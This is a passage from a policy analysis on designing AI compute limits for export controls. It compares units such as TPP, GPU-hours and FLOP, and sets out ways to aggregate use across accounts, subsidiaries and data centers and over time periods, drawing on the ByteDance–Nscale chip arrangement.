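| FLOP those chips perform in a year | 9.5 × 10^24 | 9.5 × 10^24 |
| FLOP from a quota of 6.6 million GPU-hours | 9.5 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^25 |

The FLOP figures assume 16-bit precision and 40% utilization. Under a TPP limit, a customer who moves to the newer chips can use only 333 of them and gets the same amount of computation as before. Under a limit in GPU-hours, the same customer keeps all 6.6 million hours and gets 2.3 times as much computation from them, without any amendment to the rule.

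A government that prefers GPU-hours can correct for this by weighting them. If an hour on a B200 counts as 2.27 hours on an H100, the quota no longer loosens when customers upgrade. Weighted hours amount to TPP multiplied by time, so unlike TPP alone, they can also be used to set a cumulative limit.

TPP can also make a limit tighter than intended, because a chip's highest TPP value counts whether or not the customer uses the number format that produces it. NVIDIA's *DGX B300* lists a later Blackwell server with 1.5 times the 4-bit speed of the B200 version. Each chip would therefore have 54,000 TPP, and the 12,000,000 limit would allow only 222 chips. A customer that works at 4 bits would lose nothing, but if the chip's 16-bit speed were no higher than the B200's, a customer that trains at 16 bits would get a third less computation from the newer chips than from the older ones.

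### What TPP leaves out

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's arithmetic performance, but other factors often limit the chip's speed in practice. A language model writes an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The speed of that reading, called memory bandwidth, can matter more than the number of operations per second.

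A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB. An H100 can read 3,350 GB per second, or the whole model about 48 times, which limits a single user to roughly 48 tokens per second. The H100's arithmetic units could handle about 14,000 tokens per second. Providers close much of this gap by serving many users at once, since one pass through memory can produce a token for each of them. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, but it reads 4,800 GB per second and could give that single user about 69 tokens per second.

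So two fleets with equal TPP can differ a good deal in how well they run models:

| Chip | Number within 12,000,000 TPP | Memory bandwidth per chip | Combined memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (standard) | 758 | 3,350 GB/s | 2.5 million GB/s |
| H100 NVL | 898 | 3,900 GB/s | 3.5 million GB/s |
| H200 | 758 | 4,800 GB/s | 3.6 million GB/s |
| B200 | 333 | 8,000 GB/s | 2.7 million GB/s |

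A company that mainly serves models to users and has to stay within a TPP limit may do better with H200s than with B200s, the newest chip in the table. This odd incentive exists only because the limit leaves out memory.

US agencies have started to use memory bandwidth alongside TPP. The January 2026 rule on sales to China sets a limit on both. U.S. Customs and Border Protection's *Section 232 Import Duties on Semiconductors and their Derivative Products* (2026) also uses both measures to identify the chips subject to a 25% tariff. One of its two categories covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and a bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 GB/s. The H200 falls in this category. The H100 has a TPP in the same range but too little bandwidth, so TPP alone could not have separated the two.

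TPP also leaves out networking. Developers train a large model by dividing the work among thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. The direct links on an H100 carry 900 GB/s and those on a B200 carry 1,800 GB/s, but neither figure affects the chip's TPP. The total TPP of 758 chips is also the same whether they share a fast network in one building or sit in 50 cities, although only the first arrangement is much good for training one large model.

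The first US chip controls, in October 2022, covered the most powerful chips only if they could also exchange data at 600 GB/s or more. Nvidia then made the H800 for the Chinese market, which was essentially an H100 with slower links, and BIS dropped the networking test a year later. Part of the problem was that a chip had to reach both limits before the controls applied, so a manufacturer could escape them by reducing whichever feature its customers needed least. The January 2026 rule avoids this because a chip has to be below both of its limits to qualify for the more lenient review.

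Low-precision arithmetic causes a different problem. TPP gives a 4-bit operation a quarter of the weight of a 16-bit one, which is reasonable if shorter numbers are proportionally less useful, but developers keep finding ways to use them with little loss. If a customer could do all its training at 4 bits, 333 B200s would perform 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP in a year at 40% utilization, four times as many as at 16 bits, with no change in TPP. A limit in FLOP has the opposite bias. It gives every operation the same weight, which penalizes developers who use many low-precision operations instead of fewer high-precision ones.

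Together, these factors can make TPP a poor guide to what a newer chip can do. NVIDIA projects that a B200 server will train models three times as fast as an H100 server and run them 15 times as fast, though its TPP is only 2.3 times as high. The 15-fold figure comes from a favorable test in which the system had to respond very quickly, and the speedup in ordinary use would probably be smaller. Even so, the gap suggests a TPP limit written for the H100 would become looser for inference over time.

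TPP now has a milder version of a fault that led the US government to replace an earlier unit, "composite theoretical performance", in 2006. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) explains that the old unit had not kept up with changes in computer design. In particular, it gave similar scores to systems built from cheap, widely available processors and to specialized supercomputers that mattered much more for national security.

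TPP is still a reasonable choice for export controls because anyone can calculate it before a sale, an outside laboratory can test it, and it does not depend on what the customer says about its plans. Adding memory bandwidth would make it a better measure of inference but would add a second number to update. For a limit on individual training runs, FLOP is the better unit because TPP does not measure how long a run lasts.

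### Which operations count

Policymakers who set a limit in FLOP also have to decide which operations count toward it. The narrowest definition covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. Progressively wider definitions add fine-tuning and other post-training, the compute used to make synthetic data (training material that another model generates), and inference.

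Counting only pretraining operations is no longer a good option, because developers can greatly improve a model afterwards. In *DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model and post-trained it by rewarding it for solving problems with checkable answers. Its score on a hard American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. They then raised the score to 86.7% with more inference alone, by letting the trained model try each problem many times and taking its most common answer. A computer can check answers in mathematics, and the gains may be smaller in subjects where it can't.

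The post-training also took little compute, about 101,000 GPU-hours on H800s, which is less than 4% of what DeepSeek had used to train the original model. Under a rule that merely added post-training to the total, it would have made little difference. This supports Scher and colleagues' separate limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training. DeepSeek's run would have used about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 40% utilization, just above that limit, but would have fallen below it at 20%, which is plausible for this kind of training.

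Fine-tuning raises the question of whether the compute used to train the original model should count toward the limit of the developer who fine-tunes it. Suppose a university downloads the 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example and trains it on another billion tokens. The university has used 6 × 10^20 FLOP, but the model's total training compute is a little over 6 × 10^24 FLOP. If the total counts, a small research group may need the same license as a frontier laboratory, but if only the new operations count, a company could divide one large project into several stages and start from zero at each. A sensible compromise is to count earlier stages when the same company or a connected one carried them out, and to apply a separate post-training limit to everyone else.

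Synthetic data is harder to account for. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 × 10^23 FLOP to write a trillion tokens of training material. That compute helps to build the next model just as training does, so it makes sense to include it. But if the developer bought the material from another company, the operations ran on machines that the developer neither used nor was billed for. The developer can disclose the purchase, but its cloud provider cannot calculate how much compute went into producing the material.

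Inference can use much more compute than everything else. If that same model served a trillion tokens a day to the public, it would use 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, about 12 times as much as its pretraining. A single limit on training and inference combined would mostly restrict companies with popular products, and a company with few users could use nearly its whole allowance on one very large training run. A government that cares about both training and inference should limit them separately.

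Whether to limit inference depends on the purpose of the quota. Egan and Heim left it out of their 2023 proposal, which was about developing new models, though they thought overseeing it might become useful later. The case for including it has become stronger for a government that wants to keep a rival state behind, because the rival benefits from running advanced models as well as training them. BIS took this view in November 2026, when it justified its new rule by the need to restrict compute for "training or running" advanced models. A treaty against dangerous training would also have to cover inference once models can do AI research.

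### When the provider does not know what a job does

Any rule that counts some operations and exempts others requires someone to tell them apart. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer has rented, but it may not know what the chips are doing. Post-training like DeepSeek's is particularly hard to identify because the model spends much of the run writing answers to practice problems. This is inference, so a provider could mistake the training run for a model answering customers.

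A capacity limit in TPP avoids most of this difficulty because it applies to the chips, not the work they do. The November 2026 rule gives up some of that simplicity by exempting commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or posts that a shop or social network shows each user. A data center outside China that rents 1,000 H100s (15.8 million TPP) to a Chinese retailer needs no license if the retailer uses them to recommend products, but needs one if the retailer uses them to train a language model. The retailer could switch between these uses in an afternoon without changing the chips or the bill.

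The exemption is reasonable because a system that recommends shoes poses little threat. But it means a provider can no longer check compliance from its own records alone and must partly rely on the customer's honesty. Regulators can reduce this problem by counting all compute by default and requiring customers to prove that a job qualifies for an exemption. Customers know what their jobs do, and they have a reason to provide evidence if the compute would otherwise count against their quota.

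## Deciding whose use is added together: account, project, company or data center

A limit of 12,000,000 TPP means little until the government decides whose chips to add together. Take a Chinese company that rents 2,400 H100s outside China through two subsidiaries, one in Singapore and one in Malaysia. Each subsidiary rents 600 chips from one cloud provider and 600 from another, and the four batches of chips sit in four different data centers. The total could be anywhere from 9.5 million to 38 million TPP, depending on what the rule counts:

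| What the rule adds up | Chips | TPP | Over 12,000,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One account | 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| One project | 600 to 2,400 | 9.5 to 38.0 million | Depends on the definition |
| One legal entity (a subsidiary) | 1,200 | 19.0 million | Yes |
| The whole corporate group | 2,400 | 38.0 million | Yes |
| The group's use at one data center | 600 | 9.5 million | No |
| The group's use at one provider | 1,200 | 19.0 million | Yes |

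Even a provider that knows who owns each of its customers can count only half of the chips this company uses, because a competing provider supplies the other half. The rule-writer therefore has to decide how far to trace ownership and how many providers' records to combine.

### Cloud accounts and regions

Cloud providers mostly count use narrowly. AWS's limits apply to one account in one region, so a customer who wants more machines in a second region has to make a second request (AWS, *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*). AWS also sets separate quotas for different types of hardware, including its own AI chips (AWS, *Inferentia and Trainium service quotas*), so a customer who has used up its quota for machines with Nvidia chips may still be able to rent machines with AWS's chips.

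Google Cloud's *Allocation quotas* lists a separate limit for each GPU model in each region, plus a limit on the total number of GPUs in all regions. In the company's example of an overall limit, which uses ordinary processors, a customer with room for 48 in one region but only 32 under the all-regions limit can start only 32. The overall limit stops a customer from getting a full quota in every region, but the customer can still open another project, and Google Cloud generally counts each project's use separately.

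This suits the providers, because idle chips in Ireland can't relieve a shortage in Virginia. Providers also don't much mind if a customer has several accounts, as long as it pays for all of them.

A government enforcing export controls usually doesn't care whether a Chinese company's chips are in one cloud region or three. Counting use by account would catch a customer who grows large without trying to hide it, which may be enough for a rule that only requires a report. But a customer could stay under the threshold by splitting its use across several accounts.

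### How supercomputing centers define a project

Public supercomputing centers give computing time to projects. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program awards researchers time on two of the world's fastest supercomputers, Frontier in Tennessee and Aurora in Illinois. INCITE distributes up to 60% of the available time, and two other programs share the rest (INCITE, 2025).

A principal investigator, the researcher responsible for the work, proposes a project. If INCITE accepts it, the project receives node-hours. One node-hour is one server running for one hour. The time belongs to the project and its approved users share it, according to OLCF's *New to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility?* INCITE expects awards for 2027 to be between 500,000 and 2 million node-hours on each machine. Two million node-hours would keep 228 servers busy for a year.

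Each INCITE award runs from January to December. Under the *Proposal Renewal Instructions*, investigators on a multiyear project have to apply again for its second and third years. INCITE does not extend a project beyond the approved term, so an investigator who wants to continue has to submit a new proposal.

Projects that use their hours too slowly may lose some of them. The *Pullback Policy* of ALCF, the center that runs Aurora, lets staff remove up to 30% of an INCITE project's remaining time if it has used less than 10% of its award by May 1. A project that had used 80,000 of its 1 million node-hours could therefore lose 276,000. If it were still below 10% on September 1, it could lose up to 75% of what remained. Staff decide case by case after talking to the investigator. ALCC, a smaller Energy Department program whose year starts in July, is less flexible. ASCR's *Allocation Reduction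 Information* announced that ALCC projects that had used less than 10% of their award by November 1, 2026 would lose a quarter of their unused hours.

The centers have these rules because researchers tend to start slowly. At NERSC, a supercomputing center in California, the median project had used only 46.5% of its 2023 hours by October, when almost 80% of the year had passed, according to NERSC's *Allocation Reductions*. If everyone kept their unused hours, the machine could not deliver them all before the end of the year. Unless users can save or sell an unused allowance, a government that wants to limit compute has no such reason to take it back, because a company that stays well below its limit is doing what the government wants.

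### Whether a legal cap can use projects

INCITE can count use by project without defining "project" very carefully, because a project is whatever its reviewers approved, and researchers can't use the machine without that approval. A team that wanted to double its hours by calling its work two projects would have to convince reviewers that both deserved the time. A legal cap on commercial compute would apply to companies that nobody has reviewed, so the regulation would have to define where one project ends and the next begins. It could do so by model, budget, team or declared purpose.

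The model is the best of these units for limiting training. Counting by model also covers cases where several unrelated companies pool their chips to train one model, which counting by company misses. Splitting compute between models to stay under the limit is partly self-defeating, because two models trained with half the compute each are usually not as good as one trained with all of it. As with fine-tuning, the rule has to count a developer's own earlier training stages, so that renaming a half-trained model does not reset the total. It also needs a provision for the failed runs and small experiments that come before the main run, which may use a lot of compute without producing a model that anyone keeps.

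Defining a project by its budget makes it easy for an accountant to check, but a company decides how many budgets to have and could quickly split one into three. A university lab with five small grants would count as five projects, even if all five grants paid for the same experiment.

Grouping use by team works no better, because researchers move between teams or belong to several at once, and a manager can redraw the organization chart whenever the rule makes it worthwhile. INCITE groups use roughly by declared purpose, but this depends on a reviewer who understands the science. A large AI company could describe almost everything it does as "improving our assistant", or, if it wanted more quota, it could list coding, translation and mathematics as separate purposes and train one model to do all of them.

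A government could count compute by project in a licensing system, where an official reads each application, but should not do so in a cap that applies automatically. A cap on training can count compute by model, regardless of who pays for it. If the aim is to keep a rival state behind, projects hardly matter, because a rival company with ten small projects has as much compute as one with a single large project. Companies could still report their use by project, as long as the limit applied to each company's total.

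### Splitting use to stay under the limit

Banking law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Under the US Bank Secrecy Act, a bank must file a report when a customer deposits more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. A customer who deposits $6,000 at one branch in the morning and $5,000 at another in the afternoon still triggers the report, because the bank must add together transactions it knows were made by or for the same person. The total includes deposits at all of the bank's US branches. The bank totals withdrawals separately.

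The daily total misses someone who deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday. US law therefore makes it a crime to split transactions to avoid the report, even if the customer uses several banks and earned the money honestly. In 1994 the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove the customer knew that splitting was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement later that year.

A compute quota could copy both parts. Providers would add up use across all the accounts they know belong to one customer, and the law would forbid customers from splitting their use to stay below the threshold. If the law only required providers to add up use, a customer could go to a second provider. Prosecutors enforcing only a ban on splitting would have to prove intent without anyone having assembled the totals.

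Intent would be harder to prove for compute than for cash. Few people have a good reason to make a string of $9,000 deposits, but companies routinely open separate accounts for different departments, keep test systems apart from live ones or use a second provider in case the first has an outage. Better evidence would be accounts that share a payment method, jobs that start and stop together, or large transfers of model files between accounts. A one-day window would also be too short, because a training run can last for months.

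Compute quotas also need a stricter rule on common ownership than the one banks follow. Guidance from the US Treasury in 2012 lets banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are separate customers even if one person owns them all. The presumption ends if the businesses do not operate independently, for example because they share staff and premises or pay each other's bills. But a subsidiary with its own office, staff and bank account can rent chips independently and still give its parent nearly all the benefit of them by sending it the finished model over the internet.

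### Subsidiaries and parent companies

Counting by legal entity is simple because the provider can copy each company's name and registration number from the contract, but setting up a new company costs very little. The exception for small orders in the 2025 US framework illustrates the risk. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), it allowed up to 26,900,000 TPP per calendar year, or about 1,700 H100s, to any individual "ultimate consignee", the final recipient of the goods. If each of a group's ten subsidiaries counted as a separate consignee, the group could have received about 17,000 H100s a year without a license.

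Elsewhere the framework counted by corporate group. It would have barred certain approved companies from placing more than 25% of their AI computing power outside a list of allied countries, and the total included chips belonging to "all its subsidiary and parent entities", according to the text on CustomsMobile. A company could not have avoided the limit by creating a new subsidiary, because the subsidiary's chips would have counted toward the same total.

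US export controls on China also apply to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, though for a while many exporters were unsure of this. In November 2023, BIS began to require a license for advanced AI chips going to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in a country of concern, even if the company was located elsewhere. The 2025 framework moved the provision for the most powerful chips into a new worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied.

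BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated May 31, states that exporters still need a license to send advanced computing chips to a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere outside the United States. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), published in June, confirms that the requirement also covers servers and other products that contain the chips.

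Such subsidiaries may have received a large number of chips in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* cites a South China Morning Post report that some Chinese AI companies had bought chips through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. One source put the number of servers in the hundreds of thousands. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single unnamed person and because the article's headline refers to chips rather than servers, which often contain eight chips each.

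The guidance lets "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using and servicing chips they already had until BIS announces otherwise. Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) note in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that BIS did not define "bona fide operators". They also advise exporters to check every customer's corporate structure and headquarters. CM Trade Law, a blog by lawyers at Crowell & Moring, recommends tracing "ultimate beneficial ownership", which means following the shares through each layer of companies to their final owner. KYC checks collect this information.

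The US test uses a company's headquarters as well as its place of registration. This matters for companies like ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, which registered its top holding company in the Cayman Islands. A test based only on registration would not treat it as Chinese. Headquarters are harder to fake because they are where executives actually work, although a company could move its senior staff to Singapore if its access to enough chips depended on it.

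Counting by ultimate parent also catches companies that officials may not want to restrict. Volvo Cars is based in Sweden, but Geely, a Chinese company, owns most of it. As worded, the guidance would probably require an exporter to get a license to send Volvo a single advanced AI chip. A quota can handle such cases better than an outright license requirement, because a carmaker with modest needs could stay below the threshold.

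### ByteDance's chips in Norway

ByteDance's dealings with Nscale, a British AI cloud company, show how much the choice of unit can matter. Nscale filed a prospectus in September 2026 to list its shares in New York. *ByteDance was Nscale's biggest customer before its IPO* (Dina, 2026) describes a supporting document, a $105 million loan agreement that financed 2,304 Nvidia B200 chips at a data center in Glomfjord, Norway. The agreement names a cloud services contract with a Singapore company, Spring (SG) Pte. Ltd., which is a ByteDance subsidiary according to the Financial Times. *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026) reports that Spring provided 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025.

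Each B200 has a TPP of 36,000, so the total is:

2,304 × 36,000 = 82,944,000 TPP

That is about 6.9 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule, or roughly 5,240 H100s. But a regulator checking only the legal entity would have seen a customer from Singapore, and one checking only the location would have seen a data center in Norway. Neither country is under a US arms embargo. The chips count as Chinese use only if the regulator traces the ownership from Spring up to ByteDance.

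ByteDance's name appears in neither the prospectus nor the loan agreement, and the public learned of the connection from journalists. Nscale must have known much earlier. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startup Nscale Chases ByteDance Deal and $1.8 Billion in Debt* (2025) described an offering document in which Nscale sought money by citing a pending partnership with ByteDance. That was in April 2025, about six weeks before Nscale signed the loan. A rule that makes the provider report its customers' ultimate parents would therefore have revealed the connection, which officials relying on public filings would probably have missed. The rule would work less well against a customer that deceived its provider.

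The Financial Times also reported that the arrangement was legal. Nscale had the chips and ByteDance only rented them, while the license requirement that BIS restated in May concerned chips going to a Chinese-owned company. The November rule changed this. Nscale now has to apply for a US license to keep serving ByteDance from Norway and Iceland, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Faisal (2026) in *Nscale Must Ask Washington for a Licence to Keep Renting Nvidia GPUs*.

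### Resellers, joint ventures and minority stakes

A provider's customer may not be the one who uses the chips. Sacra, an investor research company, says telecom operators can resell the provider Nscale's capacity through an alliance with the Singapore telecom company Singtel. It also says Open Innovation AI, a software company, builds Nscale's chips into its own product and aims to supply large Middle Eastern companies with 30,000 GPUs over three years. To Nscale, those companies could look like a single very large customer.

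If the rule counts all the chips a reseller rents out as the reseller's own, an honest reseller with 100 small customers may exceed the limit. If it exempts resellers, a company can avoid the quota by renting through one. The rule should count each chip once, against the final user, and require resellers to report who those users are. If a reseller refuses, the rule can count all the chips against the reseller. Resellers will reasonably object to giving their customer lists to a supplier that might poach those customers, but they could send the lists directly to the government. The November rule deals with the same problem by covering what BIS calls "direct or indirect" access.

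Regulators must decide how to count chips that the owners of a joint venture share. Suppose two companies each own half of a data center with 1,000 H100s, or 15.8 million TPP. Counting half the total against each owner puts both at 7.9 million, well below 12 million, even though one of them may use the entire data center for a month. Counting the full amount against each owner avoids this but counts the same chips twice. A better rule would follow the contract that says who may use the chips, and count the full amount against both owners only if they cannot produce such a contract.

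A data center's building and its chips can also have different owners. Under the 2025 framework, a data center could be authorized to receive chips without individual licenses, and BIS told applicants that the owner of the computing hardware should apply. This rule settles who deals with the government, but it does not determine whose quota should cover rented chips, which the cloud company usually owns.

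Minority stakes are common because AI data centers need a lot of outside money. Aker, a Norwegian industrial company, put $285 million in cash and land into Nscale and received a 9.3% stake, according to Bloomberg's *UK’s Nscale Raises $1.1 Billion in AI Data Center Frenzy* (2025). It would be strange to add Nscale's chips to Aker's total because of that stake. The two companies also announced a joint venture in July 2025 and later agreed to fold it into Nscale, AAP's *Nscale Raises $2 Billion in Series C* reports. Ownership can change while the chips stay where they are, so the rule also has to specify when providers must recheck ownership.

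Under US financial sanctions, the Treasury blocks dealings with a company if sanctioned people or firms together own 50% or more of it. Adding their shares together prevents two sanctioned investors with 30% each from escaping the rule, but a single sanctioned investor can still avoid it by holding only 49%. A test of control would catch that investor if it could appoint most of the directors, although lawyers can dispute at length what counts as control.

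An investor's contract with a cloud provider may affect its access to compute more than its shares do. A company that owns 10% of the provider and has the right to use half its chips has more compute than one that owns 60% and has no such right. A sensible rule would add a company's chips to those of any majority owner, and would count chips that a smaller investor has the right to use toward that investor's total. It would also need to cover trained models, since an investor that receives a copy of the model has gained much of what the quota was supposed to limit.

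### Data centers, providers and training across several sites

Counting by data center lets inspectors check the site itself. If the limit covers everyone there, officials don't need to know who owns each customer, and a company gains nothing by dividing its use among ten accounts in the same building. But a large commercial data center serves many unrelated customers, and a low limit on the whole site would restrict all of them because of what one might do. Counting only customers from certain countries solves this problem, but officials would again have to check who owns each customer.

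The greater weakness is that a customer can use several sites. A company with 700 H100s in each of four data centers has 11.1 million TPP at each one, just below 12 million, but 44.3 million altogether. This gap is serious if the company can use the four sites for one large job, which is often possible when there are only a few large sites with fast links between them.

Shilov (2026), in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters*, reports that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centers because one site cannot get enough power and cooling. Large developers therefore increasingly have to spread their computing across several sites. Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect data centers in different regions.

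When developers train one model at two sites, each site typically works on different data, and the sites regularly exchange the changes they have made to the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, a full set of changes takes up 200 GB. A link of 400 gigabits per second can send that in 4 seconds, while a link of 10 gigabits per second needs 160 seconds. The delay then depends on how often the sites exchange changes. Assuming a training step takes 10 seconds and the chips wait during each exchange:

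| Exchange after | Extra time with the 400-gigabit link | Extra time with the 10-gigabit link |
|---|---|---|
| Every step | 40% | 1,600% |
| Every 50 steps | 0.8% | 32% |

Less frequent exchanges can make the training less effective, so developers can reduce them only so far. But a company with good links could spread its chips over several buildings with little loss of time, and would gain a lot if each building had its own quota. The November 2026 rule therefore adds together "linked data centers", one of the provisions that Morrison Foerster says companies should consider commenting on. Such a rule still leaves out sites that work on separate jobs, whose chips also matter to a government that wants to limit a rival's total compute.

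Counting everything a customer rents from one provider would include sites with no link between them, and would be fairly easy to administer because the provider already has the billing records. But providers compete for customers, so a company that has used up its quota with one can go to another. Giving each company its own quota also would not limit a country's total use. EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026) reports deals with Tencent, ByteDance and other Chinese companies. Tencent and ByteDance have different ultimate parents, so a limit for each corporate group would give them separate quotas, while a limit for each home country would make them share one.

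To count a corporate group's use across providers, a government agency would need each provider to report each customer's TPP and ultimate parent, and would then add up the figures for the group. In the example of the Chinese company with 2,400 H100s, each of the two providers would report 19.0 million, and the agency would get a total of 38.0 million. If the limit were 30 million, neither provider could know the customer had passed it until the agency told them.

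## Choosing the period over which use is counted

Counting a customer's use also requires deciding which days to include. A customer that uses 1.2 million H100-hours in December and another 1.2 million in January complies with a limit of 1.2 million per calendar year, but has used twice its quota if the limit applies to any 12-month period.

Each possible period leaves users free to do something that another period would prevent:

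| Period | Example of a limit | What a user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| None (a capacity limit) | 12,000,000 TPP at one time | Run the permitted chips nonstop for years |
| Calendar month | 100,000 H100-hours | Train one model slowly over many months |
| Calendar year | 1.2 million H100-hours | Use two years' quota around New Year |
| Rolling 12 months | 1.2 million H100-hours in any 12 months | Use the whole quota in a few weeks, then wait |
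| One training run | 10^24 FLOP | Carry out any number of smaller runs |
| Several years | One total for 2025 to 2027, as in the US country quotas | Use everything in the first month |

The 12,000,000 TPP threshold in the November 2026 US rule has no period, so a Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for five years and get 33 million GPU-hours without passing it. A company that rented 800 H100s for one afternoon would pass it even though it used only about 4,000 GPU-hours. The provider also has to keep checking, because, as Morrison Foerster points out, the license requirement covers data centers that start serving such a customer after the chips arrive.

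### The 2025 exception for small orders

The 2025 US framework's exception for small orders, License Exception Low Processing Performance, let customers receive up to 26,900,000 TPP, or 1,699 H100s, per calendar year without a license. BIS described such quantities as well below what a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

Customers could use the exception if they were outside the countries of concern and had neither their headquarters nor their ultimate parent in one. The exporter had to ship the chips directly to the company that would own them. Sales through distributors did not qualify, and neither did transfers between companies in the same country.

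The limit covered purchases from all sellers combined. For example, a Brazilian company might buy 1,000 H100s from one exporter in March and 600 from another in September, for a total of 25.3 million TPP. It could then buy only 99 more before January.

An exporter cannot see what its competitors have sold, so the framework relied on the customer to keep count. Before each sale, the customer had to certify that the order would not take it over the limit, and the exporter had to send the certificate to BIS within 30 days of the shipment. Exporters also had to notify BIS of shipments above 3,200,000 TPP, or about 200 H100s, and customers had to notify it when they reached the 26,900,000 TPP limit. BIS could therefore have caught a customer that gave false certificates to two exporters, but perhaps only after the chips had left the country.

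The framework was less clear about which year a shipment belonged to. It limited the chips exporters sent in a calendar year, but the certificate listed the number the customer had received. A shipment that left on December 29 and arrived on January 4 could count toward either year. Rule-writers can avoid this by using the export date, which customs officials already record.

A more serious weakness was that the exception limited new purchases but not the total number of chips a customer could own. After five years of buying the full allowance, a customer would have 8,495 H100s. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, these could perform 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, just above the 10^26 threshold at which the same framework controlled exports of trained models. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* estimated that this threshold was roughly double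 the compute used to train the most advanced models of the time.

By the fifth year, a model of that size would probably be well behind the frontier, so the accumulated chips would matter less to a government that wants to stay ahead than to one that wants to ban all runs above a fixed size. A limit on installed chips would have prevented the accumulation, and the framework used such a limit for approved data centers. A chip stopped counting toward that limit if it failed or the owner resold it.

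BIS never enforced the framework, so nobody can check how customers would have used the exception with the full framework in force. The exception still stayed in the regulations for almost two years. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the announcement of non-enforcement was a rule that Congress was entitled to review. The law firm Pillsbury advised clients that the framework was still legally in effect. The November 2026 rule removed the exception, which *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (Gayed, 2026) lists among the deleted provisions. BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement at the same time, so buyers in many countries no longer needed an exception.

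### Calendar years and rolling windows

A calendar-year limit resets on January 1. If a company has a quota of 1.2 million H100-hours and uses none of it before December, the totals look like this:

| | Used in the month | Total for the calendar year | Total for the last 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 1.2 million |
| January | 1.2 million | 1.2 million | 2.4 million |

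The company needs about 1,600 H100s to use its quota this quickly. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 2.4 million H100-hours amount to 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly more than DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3. One year's quota is half that and would not be enough, but the reset lets the company train such a model in two months by using both years' quotas.

A rolling window prevents this by always counting the last 12 months. After using 1.2 million hours in December, the company regains none of its quota until the following December, when those hours start to drop out of the total. It could still use 2.4 million hours in total, but that would take at least a year.

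Companies can also benefit from the reset without trying to. A customer that rents 250 H100s for a year from July 1 and runs them continuously uses 1,104,000 GPU-hours before New Year and 1,086,000 afterwards, so it stays within a calendar-year limit of 1.2 million in both years. However, its total over the 12 months of the contract is 2.19 million.

The main drawback of a rolling window is that customers find it harder to plan around. Under a calendar-year limit, a customer knows that its full quota will return on January 1. With a rolling window, the amount available today depends on how much compute the customer was using a year ago. Someone also has to keep daily records and update the total, but cloud companies already have these records for billing, so the extra work is modest. Updating the total only once a month would reduce the work further but make the count less precise.

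Chips keep working for years, unlike GPU-hours, which are gone once used, so a rolling window on chip purchases only delays a customer who wants to accumulate chips. Under the 2025 exception, a customer could have bought 1,699 H100s in late December and another 1,699 in early January. A rolling window would have delayed the second order by almost a year, but the customer would still have ended up with 3,398 chips.

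### Short windows and long windows

A short period can block users who need a lot of compute for a brief time. Dividing the yearly quota of 1.2 million hours by 12 gives a limit of 100,000 a month. If a university needs 300,000 hours for one experiment in March and nothing for the rest of the year, it needs a quarter of the yearly quota but three times the monthly limit. The researchers would have to spread the experiment over three months, which might mean missing a deadline or paying to keep a team waiting.

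A cumulative limit becomes more like a capacity limit as the period gets shorter. A limit of 1.2 million chip-hours a year averages 3,288 a day, which is the output of 137 chips running around the clock. A daily limit set at that level would therefore block almost the same customers as a cap of 137 chips per customer.

A long window allows bursts, but it also means that a customer can do a great deal before it reaches the limit. The table shows how long customers can run different numbers of H100s continuously, starting on the first day of the period:

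| H100s in use | Days to reach 100,000 hours (monthly limit) | Days to reach 1.2 million hours (yearly limit) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 28 | 333 |
| 500 | 8 | 100 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 25 |

If the government is alerted only when a customer passes the yearly limit, a customer with 500 chips could run them for more than three months before anyone checked its work. That may be acceptable if the purpose is to limit the rival's total compute, because the customer has not yet used more than its share. But a yearly limit is a poor choice for a government that wants notice of large training runs before they finish.

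A government can avoid much of this trade-off by using two windows. It might require a report from anyone who uses more than 100,000 hours in a month, and a license from anyone who uses more than 1.2 million in any 12 months. The university would have to file a report in March but could continue its experiment. Officials would learn about the customer with 500 chips after about eight days instead of 100.

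Providers can often give even earlier notice, because large customers reserve chips in advance. AWS and Google Cloud offer discounts for one- or three-year commitments, and contracts with specialized AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave often last two to five years. A customer that reserves 500 H100s for a year is entitled to 4.38 million hours, far more than a limit of 1.2 million, so the rule could require the provider to report the reservation when the customer signs. The provider would still have to track the use of customers who rent by the hour.

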